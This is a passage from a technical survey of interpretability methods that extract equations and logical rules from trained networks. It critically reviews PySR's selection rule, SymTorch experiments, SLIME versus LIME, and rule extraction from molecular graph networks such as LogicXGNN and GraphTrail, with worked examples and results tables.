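score_j = −log(loss_j / loss_(j−1)) / (complexity_j − complexity_(j−1))

Here the loss is the equation's average error on the table, j is its place on the front, and the logarithm is the natural one. A front with four equations might look like this:

| Complexity | Loss | Score |
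|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | none |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.96 |
| 9 | 0.009 | 0.03 |

For the three-node equation, the score is −log(0.5/1.0)/2 = 0.35. The five-node equation has the highest score because its two extra nodes reduce the loss by a factor of 50. Adding another four nodes reduces the loss by only a tenth.

The score works well when the outputs follow a short equation, because the loss drops sharply once the search finds the right form. If no short equation fits, the loss declines gradually along the front, and the choice of equation can depend on tiny differences.

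By default, the current version of PySR considers only equations whose loss is at most 1.5 times the lowest on the front, and picks the one with the highest score. In the example, this limit is 0.0135 and doesn't change the choice. If the nine-node equation had a loss of 0.005, however, the limit would fall to 0.0075 and rule out the five-node equation. PySR would then choose the nine-node equation, even though its score would be only 0.17, compared with 1.96 for the five-node equation.

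*From Embeddings to Equations* (2025), which fits equations to the internal representations of transformers, uses a different rule. It chooses the simplest equation whose F1 score on held-out data is within one standard error of the best. This accounts for chance variation in the scores, but neither rule checks whether the chosen equation makes scientific sense.

### Why it helps to fit the parts separately

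As the first section explained, fitting two parts of a network separately makes the search far smaller. If each part has N candidate equations, the number to check falls from N² to 2N. Cranmer and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has 500 inputs: a series of 100 moments, each described by five numbers. The quantity to predict is

z = (g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₀₀))²

where each x stands for the five numbers at one moment, and g adds the exponential of one of them to the cosine of twice another. Call the final squaring step f.

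The original data contain the inputs and z, but not the values of g, so a search that uses only these data cannot test a candidate for g by itself. It has to combine the candidate with a candidate for f and compare the result with z, and even the correct g will give a poor fit if the f is wrong. With N candidates for each, there are N² pairs to consider.

Suppose that a neural network with the same structure has learned to predict z. One part of the network takes five numbers and returns one, and another part takes the sum of those results and returns z. A researcher can record the inputs and outputs of both parts, then compare candidates for g directly with the first part and candidates for f with the second. That takes N comparisons for g and N for f. The search for g is also easier because it involves only five input variables instead of 500.

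The two parts need not match the original g and f exactly, as long as their equations give the right answer when combined. For instance, the first part might return twice the value of g, and the second might halve the sum before squaring it. Small errors are more of a problem because they add up. If an equation for g is too high by 0.01 at every moment, the sum is too high by 1. Cranmer and colleagues therefore refitted the constants after extracting the equations.

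All of this depends on the network having separate parts that correspond to separate parts of the problem.

### Replacing part of a network with its equation

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) turns this procedure into a software library. The user chooses a part of a trained network and runs data through the model while SymTorch records that part's inputs and outputs. SymTorch then calls PySR, which fits a separate equation to each output. The user can replace the part with these equations and continue training the rest of the network. SymTorch can also treat a whole model as a single part if its inputs and outputs are numbers.

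#### Force laws from graph networks

Tan and colleagues first repeated and extended the particle experiment. They simulated four particles that interact through one of four forces: an electric force, a spring force, an attraction that weakens as 1/r, or an attraction that weakens as 1/r², where r is the distance between two particles. Their graph networks learned to predict each particle's acceleration from the positions, velocities, charges and masses.

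In these networks, one part computes a message for each pair of particles. A second part, φ, receives the sum of the messages sent to a particle and computes the acceleration. There is a mathematical reason to expect the messages to resemble forces. Leave mass aside and suppose that the network predicts perfectly. With one neighbour, φ must turn that neighbour's message e into the force it exerts. With two neighbours, the forces add up, so

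φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂)

A continuous function with this property is linear. If a message has as many components as the force, φ can also be inverted, so each message is a linear transformation of the force, such as a rotated or stretched copy. This conclusion doesn't follow if a message has 100 components and the force has two, because many different messages then produce the same force.

Tan and colleagues therefore compared an unrestricted network with four that limited the messages in some way. They looked for an equation for two message components under each force, which gave each type of network eight chances to produce the right form. The errors below are average errors in predicted acceleration:

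| Limit on the messages | Right form (out of 8) | Error, 1/r force | Error, spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (100 components) | 4 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Two components from the start | 8 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Cut to two components during training | 8 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Penalty on large messages | 6 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Penalty for departing from a normal distribution | 4 | 15.40 | 7.29 |

The count is lenient because Tan and colleagues accepted some equations that had a small stray constant or included only one of the two coordinates. Even so, the unrestricted network gave the right form only half the time, although it predicted the 1/r accelerations almost as accurately as the best network. A network can therefore predict accurately without its parts yielding a readable equation.

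The end of one Pareto front shows how the search arrived at a law. This front is for the 1/r² force and a network whose messages were reduced to two components during training. Δx and Δy are the differences between the two particles' coordinates, and m₂ is the mass of the particle sending the message. The equations omit an overall scale factor and a small added constant. The scores were calculated by applying PySR's formula to the published losses.

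| Complexity | Form of the equation | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx / r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂Δx / r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy) / r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The 18-node equation scores highest, and it has the right form. The horizontal part of an inverse-square force is proportional to Δx/r³, because Δx/r gives the direction and 1/r² the strength. The message mixes the horizontal and vertical parts, as expected from the argument about linear transformations. But the 16-node equation, which wrongly gives Δx and Δy equal weight, scores almost as high.

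The winning equation also lacks m₁, the mass of the receiving particle, although the force in the simulation depends on both masses. Tan and colleagues explain that the message part can compute an acceleration instead of a force. Dividing the force by m₁ removes m₁ from the formula, and φ then only needs to output the total acceleration. The model's predictions are the same whether the message part computes forces or accelerations.

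Tan and colleagues simplified the search by using Δx, Δy and r as inputs instead of the particles' separate coordinates. Each search then took about ten minutes on an Apple laptop chip. The search would have been harder for someone who did not already know that forces depend on relative positions.

#### Solutions from ten data points

The next experiment used physics-informed neural networks, which learn from data but are also penalised during training for violating a known differential equation. Tan and colleagues trained three networks on ten data points each. One predicted the temperature along a heated rod, another the shape of a vibrating string, and the third the position of a weight on a damped spring. They then sampled each network at 5,000 points and fitted an equation to its outputs.

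| System | True solution | Extracted equation |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) |
| Wave | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
| Damped spring | 1.005 · e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

The heat and wave equations have the right form, with constants within about 0.4% of the true ones. The damped-spring equation omits the small shift of 0.100 and partly offsets this with a lower frequency. For the heat problem, the network also estimated during training how quickly heat spreads through the rod. Its estimate was 0.196, while the extracted equation implied 0.201, which is closer to the true value of 0.200.

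This is a good test of whether PySR can recover a solution from a network, but not of whether it can discover physics, because the training already included the differential equation and, for the spring, the exact constants. Tan and colleagues also report the 13-node equation in each case, which is exactly the size of the true heat and wave solutions under their settings. The right forms were therefore on the Pareto front, but someone who did not know the answer would still have had to choose them.

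#### The Lorenz system

The Lorenz system is a set of three equations whose solutions are chaotic, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different paths:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − 2.7z

Tan and colleagues hid the system by mixing x, y and z into ten observed numbers with a random linear map. Their network had to compress the ten numbers back to three, predict how those three would change, and convert the result into changes in the original ten. They fitted equations only to the middle step, using addition, subtraction and multiplication.

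They trained the network on one half of a long simulated path and tested it on the other half. The network's mean squared error was 8.2, and replacing the middle part with equations raised it to 15.7. They then kept the equations fixed and retrained the linear map that compresses the ten numbers, which reduced the error to 12.7. All three errors are less than 0.2% of the total variance, which is about 8,630. But across 200 new trajectories, the equations had a lower error than the network.

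One possible explanation is that the test half came from the same path as the training half, so a network could score well by fitting the details of that path. Accuracy on new trajectories depends more on getting the general form of the equations right. The choice of operators may also have helped, because every candidate was a polynomial, like the true equations, while the network had to approximate them with many flat pieces.

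The extracted equations approximate the Lorenz equations well but are not equivalent to them, because they contain a few small terms that don't belong. They use different coordinates, which is to be expected, but one of them also contains a term proportional to x₁x₂². The Lorenz equations multiply at most two variables together, and no linear change of coordinates can turn such products into a product of three.

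An older method, the SINDy autoencoder, also learns simple coordinates and equations for this system. The user has to list all the terms that might appear in the equations, such as x, xy and x², and the method selects a few of them. PySR can build terms that nobody listed, but only from operators that the user allows.

### Fitting an equation near one input

Some networks are too complicated for any short equation to describe over all inputs, but it may still be possible to explain their behavior near a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME, which is designed to work with any classifier. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple surrogate to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum of a few features.

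A straight-line fit can miss an effect completely. Suppose a model computes x² and we want to explain its output at x = 0. Altered copies of the input at −1, 0 and 1 give outputs of 1, 0 and 1. The best straight line through these points is flat, so the explanation shows no effect of x, even though the output depends only on x. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* attributes unfaithful and unstable LIME explanations to this kind of curvature. It adds that LIME's separate feature-selection step makes the results even less stable, and proposes a surrogate made of several straight pieces.

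SLIME, which Kei Sen Fong and Mehul Motani introduced in 2025, uses symbolic regression instead. In the example it could simply return x². It also includes real data. In SymTorch's version, the user chooses a point x*, and the program finds the J nearest real inputs and generates synthetic points around x*. It then looks for the equation s that minimises

Σ π(z)·[f(z) − s(z)]² over the synthetic points + M·Σ [f(z) − s(z)]² over the real neighbours

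Here f is the model. The weight π(z) = exp(−‖z − x*‖²/σ²) equals 1 at x* and shrinks with distance at a rate set by σ. M determines how much the real neighbours count. A larger J usually widens the region, because the spread of the synthetic points depends on that of the neighbours.

The real neighbours help prevent the equation from mainly describing the model's behaviour on unrealistic synthetic inputs. The balance between real and synthetic inputs depends on the settings. In the SymTorch tutorial *SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)*, the number of synthetic points is zero by default, so SLIME fits only the ten nearest real inputs. The tutorial's worked example uses 50 real inputs and 10,000 synthetic ones, so the real data have little influence unless the user raises M.

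#### How SLIME compares with LIME

Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on eight standard datasets. Six were for classification, such as identifying a type of wine or predicting diabetes, and two were for predicting a number (the strength of concrete and the price of houses). For each dataset, they trained a small neural network and picked five inputs at random. They fitted both surrogates at each input and tested them on 500 new points nearby.

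SLIME did at least as well as LIME in all but one comparison. At the chosen input, its predicted probabilities were closer to the network's than LIME's were in 27 of the 30 classification cases, equally close in two and further away in one. Across the surrounding points, it agreed with the network's predicted class more often than LIME in ten cases and equally often in the other 20. It had a lower squared error in all ten numerical cases. For house prices, the error averaged about 0.4 for SLIME and 14 for LIME.

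Although SLIME beat LIME, it was sometimes unfaithful to the network. In four of the ten numerical cases it had a negative R², meaning it predicted the network's outputs worse than their local average would have. In two classification cases it agreed with the network on only 5% and 32% of nearby points. In the second, its prediction at the chosen input was almost right, so checking only that input would have hidden the problem.

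LIME's results, with an R² as low as −74 for house prices, also seem too poor for curvature alone to explain. A flat line at the local average is a linear surrogate with an R² of about zero, so a good linear fit to the same neighbourhood should not do much worse. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings, and it may have fitted its lines to a different or wider region than the one used for the test. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of using equations from the benefit of choosing a suitable neighbourhood. A linear surrogate fitted to SLIME's own points would have been a fairer baseline.

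The tutorial claims that SLIME is as interpretable as a linear surrogate. That is doubtful for some of the equations that Tan and colleagues report. For a dataset on income, one of them has this form:

1 / (x₂₄ + (x₃₃ + x₂₅)(x₃₈ + 32.90(x₄₈ + x₄₇ − 1.03(x₂₄ + x₄₉)(x₁₁ + x₆₁))) + 1.06)

In a linear surrogate, each variable's weight gives its effect. In this equation, the effect of x₁₁ depends on at least six other variables. The equation may be more faithful than LIME's, but it is harder to use as an explanation.

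#### An infinite score

The tutorial's worked example also shows a weakness in PySR's selection rule. The data form two interlocking spirals, and the model predicts which spiral a point belongs to. Near the chosen point, PySR found a rule with only six nodes that predicts class 1 if x₀ is greater than 5.84 and class 0 otherwise. Its loss was about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

PySR selected a 15-node rule that includes the cosine of the other coordinate. The rule's loss was exactly zero, so its score, which depends on the logarithm of the loss, was infinite. PySR considers only equations within 1.5 times the lowest loss, but here that limit was also zero, which excluded every equation with a nonzero loss. Nothing about the spirals suggests that the cosine is meaningful, and a person looking at the whole front would probably prefer the six-node rule.

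### When the right equation loses

Tan and colleagues found a more serious selection problem when they studied arithmetic in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. They asked it to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in a six-digit binary string. They fitted equations to its answers. For every task except counting, the correct formula was on the Pareto front, but a different equation had a higher PySR score.

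For multiplication, the selected equation was

x₁ · (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x₀)))

This is the correct product plus a small extra term. For 193 × 374, the equation gives about 72,194 instead of 72,182. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. They may be right about some of them, but the model seems unlikely to compute the sine of a three-digit number. A sine of this kind jumps up and down from one whole number to the next, so it is useful for fitting a few irregular mistakes. One could test their interpretation by asking the model new questions for which the extra term is unusually large and checking whether its errors follow the equation.

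In a sense, PySR did what the researchers asked. The model sometimes gets a product wrong, so a longer equation that captures some of its mistakes has higher fidelity than the true rule of multiplication. Someone studying multiplication would want the short equation, while someone studying the model's errors might want the long one. Here we can tell which equation is the true rule because we already know how to multiply. A researcher who extracts an equation from a model of an unfamiliar protein has no known rule to compare it with, so it is safer to publish the whole Pareto front than only the selected equation.

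Counting failed in a different way, because the correct formula, the sum of the six digits, was not on the front. The formula was not too large to find, since it needs only 11 nodes and one type of operator. The most likely reason is that the model often counts wrongly. Tan and colleagues suggest a possible connection with theoretical results on what transformers can compute, but those results concern strings of any length. Six binary digits form only 64 possible strings, so a table of the model's answers would describe its behaviour completely without an equation.

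### Too many variables and no separate parts

The examples that worked best had few variables. The number of possible equations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Each output gets its own equation, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of outputs. PySR can discard less useful inputs before the search starts, which helps when most inputs are irrelevant but not when the model uses hundreds of them.

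The internal organisation of the network can be an even greater obstacle. Tan and colleagues warn that, without a suitable structure, a network may spread one function over several components, each of which computes a fragment. An equation for one of these components could have perfect fidelity and still mean nothing to a scientist. The graph networks avoided this because their design reserved one part for interactions between pairs of particles. Most foundation models have no part reserved for forces or for any other scientific quantity. (A later section covers a transformer trained on planetary orbits whose predictions implied different force laws for different samples.)

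Tan and colleagues tested the method on a larger network by replacing layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 blocks. Each block contains a feed-forward layer, which receives and returns 1,536 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). This is far too many for symbolic regression, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, to reduce the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to eight. They then used PySR to fit eight equations to each layer.

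They measured the damage with perplexity, which reflects how uncertain the model is about the next token. The original model had a perplexity of 10.79, roughly as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. The table shows how much perplexity rose when they replaced layers with equations, kept the layers but compressed their inputs and outputs, or skipped the layers entirely. They started with the layers that mattered least.

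| Layers changed | Equations | Compression only | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

For up to three layers, the equations and compression alone cause almost the same loss, which supports Tan and colleagues' conclusion that the loss comes mainly from reducing the number of dimensions. From four layers on, the equations do clearly better. This is surprising because they also work with compressed data and only approximate the original layers. Perhaps distortion from earlier compression affects the original layers more than the simpler equations, but the experiment doesn't test this.

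Replacing one layer with equations raises perplexity by 0.44, while removing the layer entirely raises it by 0.57. The equations therefore preserve only about a fifth of what the layer contributes. The increase of 0.44 is small mainly because the model performs nearly as well without this layer, not because the equations describe it well.

The replacement failed for one of the earliest layers. Compression raised perplexity on a separate set of text by 4.8, while the equations raised it by 1,982. One possible cause is that the permitted operators included 1/x, which becomes enormous when x is close to zero, so an equation could fit thousands of recorded examples and still produce an absurd value on a new one.

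The main purpose of this experiment was to speed up the model. Replacing four layers with equations made it 9.8% faster and reduced its memory use by 10.7%. Even where the replacement works, the equations have little value as an explanation because they lack grounding. Their variables are 32 unnamed mixtures of the numbers inside the network.

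## Extracting logical rules from molecular graph models

The parts of a molecule already have names, unlike the variables in the language-model equations. Chemists describe molecules in terms of fragments, such as rings and nitro groups, and many of their questions have yes-or-no answers. For such questions, a logical formula over fragments is a more natural rule than an equation, provided that each symbol actually refers to a fragment.

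### From atoms to a yes-or-no answer

A graph network that classifies molecules starts with a list of numbers for each atom, which usually records the element. In each round of message passing, every atom combines messages from the atoms bonded to it and updates its own list:

new state = UPDATE(old state, combined messages from bonded atoms)

After two rounds, an atom's state depends on everything up to two bonds away. The network then typically averages the final states of all the atoms, and a last layer converts the average into a probability for each class.

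A rule for such a network might look like this made-up one for mutagenic molecules, which cause mutations in DNA:

mutagenic if (nitro group AND six-carbon ring) OR (three fused rings AND NOT acid group)

This is disjunctive normal form, an OR of ANDs. Each symbol is a predicate, a statement that is true or false of a given molecule. A molecule counts as mutagenic if every predicate in at least one bracket is true of it.

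### How LogicXGNN builds a rule

Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LOGICXGNN*, extract rules of this form from networks that are already trained. Their method has five steps.

The method first gives every atom a code for the shape of its surroundings, as far out as the network's message passing reaches. The code is a hash, a short string computed so that identical shapes get identical strings. It does not depend on the atoms' elements, so a carbon and a nitrogen that each have three neighbours can have the same code.

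LogicXGNN next identifies which parts of the network's internal state matter by fitting a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the averaged state of each molecule. The tree selects a few informative numbers from that state and a threshold for each. LogicXGNN then applies the same thresholds to individual atoms, which gives each atom a short pattern of yes/no values.

An atom's shape code and its yes-or-no pattern together define a predicate. The predicate is true of a molecule if at least one of its atoms has both.

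In the fourth step, LogicXGNN records which predicates are true of which training molecules and fits a second decision tree to this table. Each path through the tree is an AND, and the rule for a class is the OR of all the paths that end in that class. The user can limit the tree's depth to keep the rule short. The table includes only molecules that the network classifies correctly, so the tree is fitted without any examples of the network's mistakes.

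Two predicates may share a shape and differ only in their yes-or-no pattern, which a chemist cannot interpret. In the last step, grounding, LogicXGNN fits further decision trees that distinguish such predicates by their input features, such as the elements involved. It pools atoms in interchangeable positions, like the two oxygens of a nitro group, so a grounding rule can require "exactly one oxygen in these positions" without ordering the positions arbitrarily.

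### A worked example with five graphs

Geng and colleagues illustrate the method with five small graphs. Each node has a type, A or B, and a degree, which is its number of neighbours. The network uses one round of message passing and represents each node with two numbers. It gives label 0 to the first three graphs and label 1 to the other two.

One of the two numbers is enough to separate the labels. Its averages are 0.125, 0.12 and 0.117 for the graphs with label 0, and 0.295 and 0.272 for those with label 1. The first decision tree puts the threshold at 0.18. In this example the shape of a node's surroundings comes down to its degree, so combining degree with the threshold gives six predicates:

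| Predicate | Degree | Above 0.18? | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 | G5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | no | true | true | true | true | true |
| p2 | 1 | yes | true | false | true | false | true |
| p3 | 2 | yes | false | false | false | true | true |
| p4 | 3 | no | true | false | true | true | false |
| p5 | 4 | yes | false | true | false | false | false |
| p6 | 4 | no | false | false | false | false | true |

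The predicate p3 is the only one that is true of G4 and G5 and false of the other graphs, so the second tree needs only one split. Grounding then shows that p1 nodes are of type A and p2 nodes are of type B, but the rule uses neither predicate. No other predicate involves degree 2, so p3 needs no further detail. The final rule is that a graph has label 1 if some node has degree 2 and label 0 otherwise.

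Five graphs are too few to establish this rule. G4 and G5 each contain a triangle and the other three contain no rings, so "contains a triangle" fits the data just as well. The degree rule is more plausible for this network, because one round of message passing cannot reveal whether a node's two neighbours are linked to each other. Running the network on a chain of three nodes would test this directly, because the chain has a node of degree 2 but no triangle.

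The example also shows how a rule can lose information when it replaces an average over nodes with a condition on a single node. The degree-2 nodes have values of about 0.5, and most other nodes have 0.1. Suppose a larger graph has one degree-2 node with a value of 0.5 and nine other nodes with 0.1. The average is 0.14, which is below the threshold and points to label 0, but the rule gives label 1 because the graph contains a degree-2 node. The two disagree because the network's average depends on how common a pattern is, which the rule ignores once the pattern occurs.

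### What the rules look like for real molecules

Mutagenicity, a standard dataset, contains 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. With a tree depth of three, LogicXGNN gives this rule:

mutagenic if (NOT p2 AND p20 AND NOT p66) OR (p2 AND NOT p38 AND NOT p64) OR (p2 AND p38 AND p17)

To read it, a chemist has to look up six predicates, each with common example fragments and sometimes a grounding rule. The grounding rules can be complicated too. For example, one predicate from another dataset, BBBP, holds in two cases. In the first, a certain position has an oxygen and at least one of four nearby bonds joins carbon to oxygen. In the second, that position has no oxygen, at least two of the four bonds join carbon to oxygen, and none joins carbon to nitrogen.

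Some of the complexity is unnecessary. BBBP records whether about 2,050 molecules can pass from the blood into the brain, and the published rule for one of its classes has six brackets and seven predicates. Two pairs of brackets differ only in whether a particular predicate is true or false, so that predicate makes no difference and each pair can be merged. The result has four brackets and five predicates. The rule for the other class is

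(NOT p38 AND NOT p5 AND NOT p31) OR (p38 AND NOT p61 AND NOT p20)

The first bracket lists only absent features. It may describe the network well, but it gives a chemist little idea of what makes a molecule belong to the class.

### When the displayed fragments don't match the rule

Two methods earlier than LogicXGNN also extract logical rules from graph networks. Both first learn a formula over abstract concepts and then choose a fragment to represent each concept. The formula can match the network's predictions even when the fragments shown to the chemist are misleading.

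*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa et al., 2022) introduced GLGExplainer, which uses an existing local method to find the fragment of each molecule that most influences a graph neural network's prediction. A second network turns these fragments into vectors and groups them into clusters, and a third learns a logical formula over the clusters that matches the original network's predictions. GLGExplainer then displays the fragment closest to the centre of each cluster.

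On the Mutagenicity dataset, the method of Azzolin and colleagues used only two clusters, one for nitro groups and one for everything else, so its rule amounted to "mutagenic if it contains a nitro group". They reported a fidelity of 81%. Chemists also associate mutagenicity with three or more fused rings, but a formula over these two clusters cannot express that.

In *GRAPHTRAIL*, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and got a fidelity of only 62%. They attribute the difference partly to test data leaking into the original experiment. When they replaced each cluster in the formula with its displayed fragment, so that a concept counted as present only if the molecule contained that fragment, fidelity fell to 53%. This happened because the fragments within a cluster often had quite different structures, and one example could not represent them all.

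GraphTrail uses a graph network's computation trees as the concepts in its rules. An atom's computation tree has the atom at the root, its neighbours on the next level, their neighbours on the level after that, and so on, with one level for each round of message passing. The tree contains everything the network uses to compute the atom's state. GraphTrail ranks the trees by their Shapley values, which measure how much each tree contributes to the network's performance, averaged over combinations with other trees. It then uses PySR to find a formula that combines the top-ranked trees using only AND, OR, NOT and XOR (exactly one of two).

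Computation trees are faithful to the network but hard to read, so GraphTrail replaces each with the most common fragment that produces it. However, different fragments can produce the same tree. In a ring of identical atoms, every atom has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on, so a ring of three and a ring of six have identical trees. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that swapping one such fragment for another gives a new formula with the same fidelity. Fidelity can't be used to choose which fragment to display, because the network doesn't distinguish between them.

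GraphTrail's public code also has a bug, which Geng and colleagues found. When the code matches atom labels to positions in a fragment, it assumes that two lists are in the same order, and a comment in the code marks this assumption as incorrect. The resulting fragments can be chemically impossible, such as a ring that includes a hydrogen atom, which normally forms only one bond. Geng and colleagues report that GraphTrail's developers confirmed the problem and had redrawn the fragments in their paper by hand. This weakens one of the GraphTrail paper's most attractive results, that the formula for Mutagenicity contained or partly matched six of eight fragment types that chemists already link to mutations.

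### Measuring fidelity on the fragments themselves

Geng and colleagues propose data-grounded fidelity, which tests a rule in the form that the chemist sees:

Fid_D = Σ w(G) · [rule(G) = network(G)] / Σ w(G)

The sums run over the test molecules G. The bracket equals 1 if the rules and the network agree and 0 otherwise, and the weight w(G) prevents the larger class from dominating the score. The rules' answer counts only if exactly one class rule is true. Suppose the network classifies two molecules as mutagenic and two as harmless. The rules agree with it on one molecule from each class. Both class rules are true for the third molecule, and neither is true for the fourth. With equal weights, the score is 50%, even though the rules never gave a clear wrong answer.

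The table compares this measure with fidelity over the abstract concepts, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Mutagenicity, concepts | Mutagenicity, fragments | BBBP, concepts | BBBP, fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLGExplainer | 62.2% | 39.0% | 52.5% | no rules |
| GraphTrail | 73.9% | 65.9% | 97.2% | 50.0% |
| LogicXGNN | not reported | 81.4% | not reported | 85.3% |

GraphTrail's results on BBBP show how misleading the abstract measure can be. Its formula agreed with the network on 97.2% of molecules, but none of the fragments it displayed was valid. A rule that depends on finding those fragments gives the same answer for every molecule, so it scores 50% when the two classes are weighted equally. On Mutagenicity, the score dropped by only eight percentage points.

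GLGExplainer's 39.0% is below that level because of the penalty for ambiguity. On Mutagenicity, one of its fragments for one class is part of a larger fragment for the other, so a molecule that contains the larger fragment can satisfy the rules for both classes. Giving such molecules a default answer would probably have raised the score.

Geng and colleagues add three further measures. Coverage is the share of molecules in a class that the rule still classifies correctly after all invalid fragments are removed. Stability is the number of fragments that appear in all three runs, divided by the largest number in any one run. Validity is the share of displayed fragments that are real chemical fragments found in the data.

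| Measure | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity: coverage, mutagenic | 6.1% | 0.0% | 80.1% |
| Mutagenicity: coverage, non-mutagenic | 75.0% | 78.5% | 82.6% |
| Mutagenicity: stability | 40.0% | 37.5% | 66.7% |
| Mutagenicity: validity | 100% | 61.9% | 100% |
| BBBP: coverage, class 0 | no rules | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| BBBP: coverage, class 1 | no rules | 0.0% | 98.2% |
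| BBBP: stability | no rules | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| BBBP: validity | no rules | 0.0% | 100% |

Geng and colleagues contradict themselves about how many of GraphTrail's fragments for Mutagenicity are chemically valid. They write in the introduction that none are, but their table of results gives 61.9%. The introduction may refer to the simplified rules in the paper's illustrations, which use three concepts per class, while the table uses each method's default settings. They don't explain the difference, and the table is the better source because it covers three full runs. The introduction also gives GraphTrail's fidelity over abstract concepts as 66%, but the table gives 73.9%. The 66% appears to be the fragment-based figure, which is 65.9% in the table.

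LogicXGNN achieves perfect validity because it takes its fragments directly from the training molecules. A valid fragment can still be uninformative, such as a short carbon chain that occurs in most molecules, and Geng and colleagues did not ask chemists to judge the rules. Coverage on BBBP is also very uneven, which the single fidelity figure of 85.3% does not show. Each run trained a new network, so the stability figures partly reflect differences between the networks.

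### How much better is LogicXGNN?

The results are strong evidence that a formula can match a network even when its displayed fragments do not. They are weaker evidence for the size of LogicXGNN's advantage, because the comparison favours it. LogicXGNN counts a predicate as present if the molecule contains a known fragment or satisfies the grounding rule, while the other methods need an exact match to a single fragment. Geng and colleagues also report LogicXGNN's best result across several tree depths, and don't say whether they chose the depth on separate data. Some of GraphTrail's poor performance comes from a programming error, and a corrected version might do considerably better.

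The claim that LogicXGNN is 10 to 100 times faster also depends on which method it is compared with. On Mutagenicity, it took about 610 seconds, while GraphTrail took 20,050 and GLGExplainer took 730.

Extracted rules can also be tested on artificial data, where the true rule is known. In BAMultiShapes, a dataset that Azzolin and colleagues created, random graphs may contain a house, a wheel or a grid, and the correct label is 1 if exactly two of the three are present. Their network wrongly gave label 1 to every training graph that contained all three shapes. GLGExplainer's formula included the same mistake, which shows that rule extraction can expose errors in a network that the true labels alone would not reveal. However, Armgaan and colleagues later measured GLGExplainer's fidelity on this dataset at only 48%.

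Geng and colleagues report that LogicXGNN recovers the rule "at least two of the three shapes", which is correct except for the rare graphs with all three. But their network was only 80.5% accurate, so a rule that reproduced the true labels perfectly would disagree with it on about a fifth of the graphs. Recovering the true rule is therefore not evidence of high fidelity. Two other network designs were only 47.5% accurate on this dataset, and LogicXGNN matched both with 100% fidelity. Those two networks had probably learned to give almost every graph the same label, which a simple rule can reproduce.

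### What would change for a large pretrained model

All these experiments used small networks, typically with two or three rounds of message passing, trained from scratch for one task. Applying LogicXGNN to a large pretrained chemistry model such as UMA would require changing almost every step.

The shape codes work because small neighbourhoods recur, and many molecules contain a carbon with the same arrangement of atoms within two bonds. UMA links atoms by distance, not by chemical bonds, so an atom can have dozens of neighbours, and after several rounds its surroundings may include the whole molecule. Almost every atom would then have its own code, and a predicate learned from one molecule would seldom apply to another. Moving an atom slightly could also change its code by adding or removing a link. Chemists could supply a list of fragments instead, but the rule could then use only those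 fragments.

Another difference is that UMA predicts an energy rather than a class, so the decision trees would have to predict numbers. Its inputs also include exact positions, so a rule would need thresholds on distances and angles. Geng and colleagues show that their grounding step can produce thresholds for continuous features, but they demonstrate this on random numbers rather than real measurements.

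The thresholds on internal states are another weak point because they apply to individual units, which seldom make good variables in a large network. Researchers might first need a sparse autoencoder. Padalkar and Gupta (2025) tackled a similar problem in computer vision in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*. They point out that image transformers have no separate components that each detect one concept, and that information from any part of the image can affect any other part. They therefore added a layer in which only a few units are active, trained those units to respond to recognisable concepts, and extracted rules over them. The rules then made the classifications themselves and were 5.14% more accurate than the standard transformer. Rules over learned concepts can therefore work well, but these rules belong to a modified system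 that makes different predictions from the original.

The amount of data would also matter more than the size of the model. LogicXGNN's running time grows roughly with the square of the total number of atoms (or nodes, in other kinds of graphs). On 12,725 social networks of software developers, it took about three and a half hours and used up to 85 gigabytes of memory. UMA's training set is far larger, so a researcher would have to work with a small sample of it.

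Building a readable network from the start would avoid these problems, but it would mean giving up the pretrained model. *The DM2L team publishes at NeurIPS 2025*, an announcement from the French computer science laboratory LIRIS, describes one such network, LogiX-GIN, whose decisions people can read directly as logical rules.

### Scoring combinations of atoms in a single molecule

A local rule explains a single prediction, so it does not need patterns that recur across molecules. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) presents a local explainable AI (XAI) method that scores logical combinations of features, such as "this oxygen AND this hydrogen".

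The method splits a prediction into contributions from every possible set of features:

f(X) = Σ μ(L), summed over all sets of features L

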